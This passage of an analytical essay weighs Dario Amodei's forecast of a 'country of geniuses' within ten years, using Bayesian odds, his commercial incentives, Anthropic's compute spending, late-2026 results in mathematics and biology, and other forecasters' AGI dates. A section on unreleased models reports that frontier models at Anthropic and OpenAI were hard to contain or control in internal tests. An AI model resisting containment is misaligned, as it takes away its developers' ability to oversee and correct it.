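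The 5% for uncheckable tasks has less support, because Amodei gave no measurements of how far skills carry over to them, and models showed weak judgment in METR's later tests. A forecaster who accepts his figure for shocks but sees a 20% chance that models won't fully master such tasks within ten years would put the overall chance at 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%.

### How much evidence does the rise require?

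Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Going from 50% (odds of 1:1) to 90% (9:1) takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning it is nine times more likely if the scaling hypothesis is true than if it is false. Five independent results with a ratio of 1.55 each are enough, since 1.55⁵ ≈ 9. For example, a result has a ratio of 1.55 when it is 93% likely if scaling works and 60% likely if it doesn't.

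Results from between 2019 and early 2026 include GPT-3, GPT-4, the first reasoning models, the spread of RL to many kinds of task, and AI that writes most of a company's code. These five results are not independent, because a handful of laboratories produced them all with the same basic network design and much of the same training text. Someone who had seen the first three should therefore have been less surprised by the other two.

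If every pair of n results has a correlation of ρ, together they carry roughly the weight of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. The next table shows what this does to five results with a ratio of 1.55, starting from 50%.

| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent results | Combined ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 67% |
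| 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 61% |

With a correlation of 0.5, each result would need a ratio of about 3.7 to justify 90%. A ratio that high is hard to defend for GPT-4, because many people who doubted scaling also expected it to be better than GPT-3. It is more plausible for the reasoning models, because sceptics had said good reasoning would not come.

Half of Amodei's remaining 10% doubt concerns wars and similar events, so his confidence in scaling itself has risen from 50% to about 95%, or odds of 19:1. For five independent results to raise it that far, each would have to be about 1.8 times as likely if the scaling hypothesis is true as if it is false.

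#### Early obstacles and late ones

The evidence so far rules out some kinds of failure much better than others. Suppose that in 2019 a forecaster gave scaling a 50% chance of success, put 40% on obstacles that would have shown up by 2026, and put the last 10% on obstacles that would appear only near the end. If none of the early obstacles has appeared, the probability of success is now 50 / (50 + 10), or 83%. To reach 90% from the same starting point of 50%, the forecaster must have put no more than 5.6% on the late obstacles.

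Falling loss and better programming are strong evidence against the idea that scaling would stop working early. They are much weaker evidence about whether models will learn a job over six months or recognise an important scientific question, because we would have seen much the same progress so far even if models were never going to gain those abilities. Whether the 90% figure seems justified should depend mostly on how likely a reader thinks it is that progress will stall at such a late stage.

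#### The missing deadline

As Amodei remembers it, his 2019 estimate had no date. Suppose he had meant a 50% chance that the country of geniuses would arrive before 2029, with possible arrival dates following a bell curve centered on that year with a standard deviation of five years. If it had not arrived by the start of 2026, the same curve would give it an 89% chance of arriving by the start of 2036. On that reading, he could have gone from 50% to about 90% just by waiting.

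That reading doesn't fit Amodei's words very well. He told Patel that in 2019 he "thought I saw something", which sounds like doubt about whether scaling would work at all, while the bell curve assumes that it works eventually. If he doubted scaling itself, he did need strong evidence to go from 50% to 90%.

### How far should anyone trust him?

Amodei has a commercial interest in the forecast. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Anthropic earns most of its revenue by selling access to its models, so its success depends on how good the technology becomes. In the submission with the 2026 and 2027 dates, Anthropic also asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 and to use AI throughout its own work. Both requests make more sense if powerful AI is close. But in June Amodei called for binding safety tests and government power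 to block the release of models that fail them, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. His interests are a reason to discount his firmest public statements, but a weaker reason to doubt a probability he explained in detail to a sceptical interviewer.

His memory is a bigger problem for the 50% figure. He told Patel that he first saw scaling "back in 2019", but by his own account he wrote a document about it in 2017. He may have meant the scaling of language models. He also misremembered *Machines of Loving Grace* in the interview, saying he had written that powerful AI would come in 2026, maybe 2027, when the essay said only that it could. He made that mistake after 16 months, so his memory of a number from seven years earlier is not reliable to within 10 or 20 percentage points.

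People also listen to Amodei partly because he turned out to be right and partly because his dates are early. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz told him that people who knew him described his timeline as about the shortest of any major lab head, and asked why anyone should believe it. Early dates call for some caution, because if five equally well-informed people give dates that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of two years, the earliest will on average be about 2.3 years too early. Adding 2.3 years to Amodei's three-year hunch moves it from early 2029 to the middle of 2031, still well within ten years.

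In his favour, Amodei sees models months before the public does, and this does not seem to have made him exaggerate. In February he told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The estimates that followed METR's study in November were much higher.

But Amodei's colleagues see the same models. Redwood Research wrote in November 2025 that it knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Jack Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though many expected it not much later. So inside knowledge supports a short forecast, but not his in particular.

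Amodei also committed to scaling years before it became popular. This is good evidence that he meant what he said and some evidence of good judgment, but one success isn't enough to tell whether his 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten.

All of this casts more doubt on Amodei's near-term dates than on his ten-year figure. Redwood gave powerful AI only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, but still thought it more likely than not within ten years.

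### Would a believer buy more compute?

Patel was also testing Amodei's confidence when he asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more compute. Someone who expects a country of geniuses within one to three years should want as many data centers as possible, but Amodei described Anthropic's spending as more restrained than its rivals'.

Amodei answered that buying too much too early could bankrupt Anthropic. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. He calculated that if this growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of the year and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To prepare for that, Anthropic would have to commit to about $1 trillion a year for five years. But if revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027. A delay in the geniuses' arrival from mid-2027 to mid-2028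 would be just as ruinous.

This answer is consistent with his probabilities. Whether a purchase for 2027 pays off depends on what happens that year, and a 90% chance within ten years gives little information about any one year. The three-year version of his hunch gives only a 35% chance that the geniuses exist by the end of 2027, and customers would still have to start paying for them.

A standard result about repeated bets, the Kelly criterion, shows how much difference the odds make. To make money grow as fast as possible in the long run, a gambler should stake the fraction

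p − (1 − p)/b

on a bet that wins with probability p and earns a profit of b times the stake. If the profit is three times the stake, the best fraction is 13% when p is 35%, and 87% when p is 90%. It reaches 100% only when the bet can't lose.

Amodei's other argument was weaker. He questioned whether spending $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than spending $300 billion, since results improve only with the logarithm of compute. This is a good point about training. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a test score, going from $300 billion to $1 trillion adds about five. But Patel wanted to use the compute to run geniuses, and the number of copies grows in proportion to spending, so $1 trillion buys more than three times as many. Amodei would need to show that the extra geniuses would have little useful to do.

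Patel then pointed out that even if the slowest version of Amodei's hunch were right, somebody should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei replied that the industry was moving in that direction. He put the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, so the 300 gigawatts he expected in 2029 would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. The industry's actual plans are well short of that spending, which suggests that the people financing data centers are less confident than he is, or doubt that the profits would go to them.

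A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* made a related objection, that Anthropic's projection of $34.5 billion in revenue for 2027 was far too small for a company expecting AGI that year. The projection turned out to be far too low, since the growth rates in Anthropic's securities filing imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone. It was therefore a poor guide to how fast the technology would improve, though it may still have reflected what the company believed.

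Anthropic's caution also proved expensive. Tenfold annual growth would have taken its revenue from an annual rate of $10 billion in January to about $56 billion by the end of September, but by then the actual rate was about $65 billion. The company had to cover the shortfall in compute with costly short-term contracts, and it reported its largest commitments only after the revenue had arrived. Anthropic seems to base its spending mainly on what customers already pay, with some room for growth, rather than on Amodei's forecast. It had told the government to expect powerful AI by early 2027, and it acted as though that was possible, but it did not stake its survival on that date.

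His call for a slowdown is harder to interpret. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. But he had asked the whole industry to slow down, and a laboratory that did so alone would mostly just lose customers to its rivals. The request is evidence that he expects powerful AI soon, since someone who privately thought it was decades away would have little reason to ask. It can't confirm the 90% figure, because someone who saw a 60% chance of powerful AI within ten years would have nearly as much reason to ask.

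## How close is AI in December 2026, and what do forecasters now expect?

By December 2026, AI clearly had one of Amodei's six properties, cooperation between copies, and partly had the other five. Forecasts of when AI will outperform people at nearly all mental work range from 2027 to about 2050.

Amodei set no pass marks, so the verdicts in this table are judgments.

| Property | State in December 2026 | What is still missing |
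|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Partly met | Choosing questions, building theories, judgment |
| Interfaces | Partly met | More skill than the best people |
| Long tasks alone | Partly met | Reliability, and work without a clear goal |
| Physical tools | Partly met, on thin evidence | Skilled use of robots and laboratory equipment |
| Copies and speed | Partly met | Thinking at ten times human speed |
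| Cooperation | Met | |

### Intelligence

The best evidence comes from mathematics. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven, with very little help.

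The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took much more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November after months of work with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. There is no ordinary paper, and the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

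The proof is correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs checked the reasoning. But nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. One number theorist said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That sounds like Sanderson's first possibility, a proof that joins existing fields, but it's too early to rule out a new theory somewhere in the 17 million lines.

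Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers that construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean has checked the main result.

Models have therefore passed Amodei's test in mathematics, at least for questions that someone else has asked. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), a conversation published in September, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models still struggled with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions. Two weeks later, in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he wrote that models were resolving major open questions autonomously and that he expected the trend to continue for another year.

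The philosopher Toby Ord likewise sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes Ord and agrees that progress has favoured work such as finding counterexamples. The exotic spheres, which came three weeks after Patel's essay, are also counterexamples. But Patel argues that the abilities Ord finds missing matter less than people thought, because models solved a Millennium Prize problem without them.

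Forecasting is a useful test outside mathematics because it requires judgment, but events eventually show who was right. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The AI forecasters are now about as good as professionals. Amodei's first property requires them to be better than the very best, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

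Writing is harder to assess, since no program can check whether a novel is good. No writing by a model seems to have been received as well as the proofs were. In METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

### Working alone and in teams

According to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with 10,000 agents that used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. A single agent working at the same pace would have needed about a century. Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on teams of agents, said the company uses such teams because nobody wants to wait years for one model to finish thinking.

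Teams also waste some effort, because no agent has all of the others' findings. Brown said that researchers don't yet have good science on how teams of this size scale. The result shows that thousands of copies can finish a very hard project together, which is enough to meet Amodei's last property, but we can't tell from it how much worse a team of 1,000 would have done.

A search in biology is less clear evidence. In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about ten years of full-time work in total, and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026),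 Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If that is right, the agents probably reached the result independently of the Copenhagen team, but Mestre's point about guidance still applies. Either way, human researchers had already found much the same thing, so the search suggests that the agents can match good specialists working very fast, but not yet that they can surpass them.

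Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still led most of the work. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 worth of use a day to over $7,000 a day during the summer.

### Interfaces and physical tools

Models can use a computer much as a remote worker does, but Amodei's definition requires them to do it better than the best people in the world. They are far from that outside programming. Patel said in late November that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. He pointed out that IT is about 1% of the economy and well-specified coding tasks are only a small part of IT. Erdil forecasts that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027, which implies that it can't yet.

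The evidence on physical tools is the thinnest. Anthropic's agents searched databases. In early October nobody knew what the new enzymes did, which researchers would normally find out through laboratory experiments. Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, so he evidently thinks they are slower or less capable now. Amodei requires only that the system can operate physical tools through a computer, and existing models can do some of this. But none of the autumn's well-known results tested whether they could run a laboratory as well as an experienced scientist.

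### Copies and speed

The Navier–Stokes run gives a rough measure of how fast AI agents work. If the 130 billion tokens were all output and every agent worked throughout, each produced about 41 tokens a second. That is slightly faster than the page every 20 seconds that Amodei had in mind in 2024. It is about five times the speed at which Epoch AI assumes people think, which is half of Amodei's minimum of ten times human speed.

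Patel calculated that the run contained as much thinking as a person could do in 4,000 years of full-time work. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens per working day gives about 2,200 years.

The number of copies may already be high enough. The run used about 35 billion tokens a day, or 0.2% of the 19 trillion that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's models produced daily in late 2025. That output would support more than 500 such teams, or over five million agents, if the new model needs no more compute per token than the models OpenAI's customers were using then. It probably needs more, which would reduce the number, although OpenAI has also added hardware since.

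### Models that outsiders cannot use

OpenAI got its September, October and December results with unreleased models. On 24 November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

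AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI stopped training its frontier models on the live internet, citing "significant risks".

A country of geniuses could therefore exist inside a company before the public has access to one. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would lengthen the delay. Outsiders would have to judge from the results a company chose to publish, which are unreliable in both directions. These results come from models more capable than anything on sale, but a company has more reason to announce a famous proof than to announce that the same model failed to edit a video.

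### The forecasts

Many forecasters changed their dates in the weeks after METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions and those of many sceptics. Because several forecasters were responding to the same study, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their dates independently.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* in August moved the dates slightly earlier again. By then Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance that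 a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. In November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that this would probably happen in 2027. Three revisions in the same direction within a year suggest that the earlier ones were too small.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and says he is "updating nearer and nearer" (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI", the lowest level he would call AGI, a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). In a podcast interview, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe a 1/3" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

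| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | Country of geniuses | 90% within ten years; a hunch of about 50% within one to three |
| Experts on the LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2047 |
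| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Likely if the scaling laws continue for a year or two |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI at least equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
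| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one third within a year, without a slowdown |
| Legg | 25 November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Same | About 20% before 2029 |
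| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Christiano's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are closer than they appear. If the chance of superintelligence arriving were one third each year, the cumulative chance would reach about 57% by the start of 2029. Legg's forecast has hardly changed since 2011, when he gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

Hassabis gave no probability for his forecast of two to three years. Under Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders' forecasts, that range would become two to nine years, though Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts.

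#### Why the surveys give later dates

The newest large survey of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, predates the autumn's results. It defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job and costs no more than five times as much as a person. An unreleased model would not count.

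The median year of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the typical expert considered 80% likely. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than 50%.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts were too slow. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. On METR's latest trend, that could happen early in 2027. Williams reports that in a later round, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. Specialists did no better, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, might come in 2050.

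These errors are a good reason to move the survey's dates earlier, but they can't show by how much, because they all concern programming and mathematics, while the definition covers every desk job.

### From mathematics to AI research

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

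Patel argues that the same kind of skill is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so settled conjectures have limited value unless they lead to new theory. AI companies mainly want to know which training method gives a better model, and they will use one that nobody can explain.

He gives the Transformer as an example of something an AI might have found sooner by systematically combining known ideas. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified attention as a way to train networks in parallel and carry information across long texts.

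But the Transformer's advantage was small in tiny models, so an AI researcher that tested thousands of ideas cheaply could have passed it over.

Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks one year could then bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He accepts that GPT-6 is still narrow, but it does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. In his view, another improvement of that size would produce AI as general as people are.

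### Erdil's case for 2040

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, told Patel that he disagreed with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about a "software-only singularity". This is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, running on fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. The loop would have to continue through many factors of ten before it ran out, and might bring ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he doesn't think the evidence supports a higher one.

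If the loop fades early, progress again depends on building data centers and collecting data about other kinds of work, both of which take years. A median of 2040 for full automation is therefore reasonable even for someone who expects excellent AI researchers soon. If one treats Erdil's two figures as dates for the same event, he gives it about a 10% chance a year until 2029 and then only about 4% a year until 2040. This unusual drop reflects the same possibility that the loop fades, since it will become clear in the next few years whether the loop works.

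Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate afterwards, probably by a lot, and AI's weaknesses, such as learning too little from each example, to "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil can accept that AI research will be automated and still reject what Kokotajlo expects to follow. They disagree about whether an automated researcher, with only the compute and outside data it already has, could make its successors better than people at everything besides AI research.

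METR's study does not resolve this. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first largely endorsed the study's findings but came to think that forecasters were changing their dates too quickly. He points out that the study measured progress towards automating AI research, while people with late dates mostly doubt the step after that. They expect AI companies to run short of data from fields outside AI, however good their automated researchers are.

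Patel has some evidence on the other side. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public collections of training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026. As Patel describes it, better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate new examples, which they could do without expertise in any other subject. An AI system doing research could do this work too. But filtering helps only when the useful text is already in the collection, and most of what Patel's video editors learn on the job isn't there.
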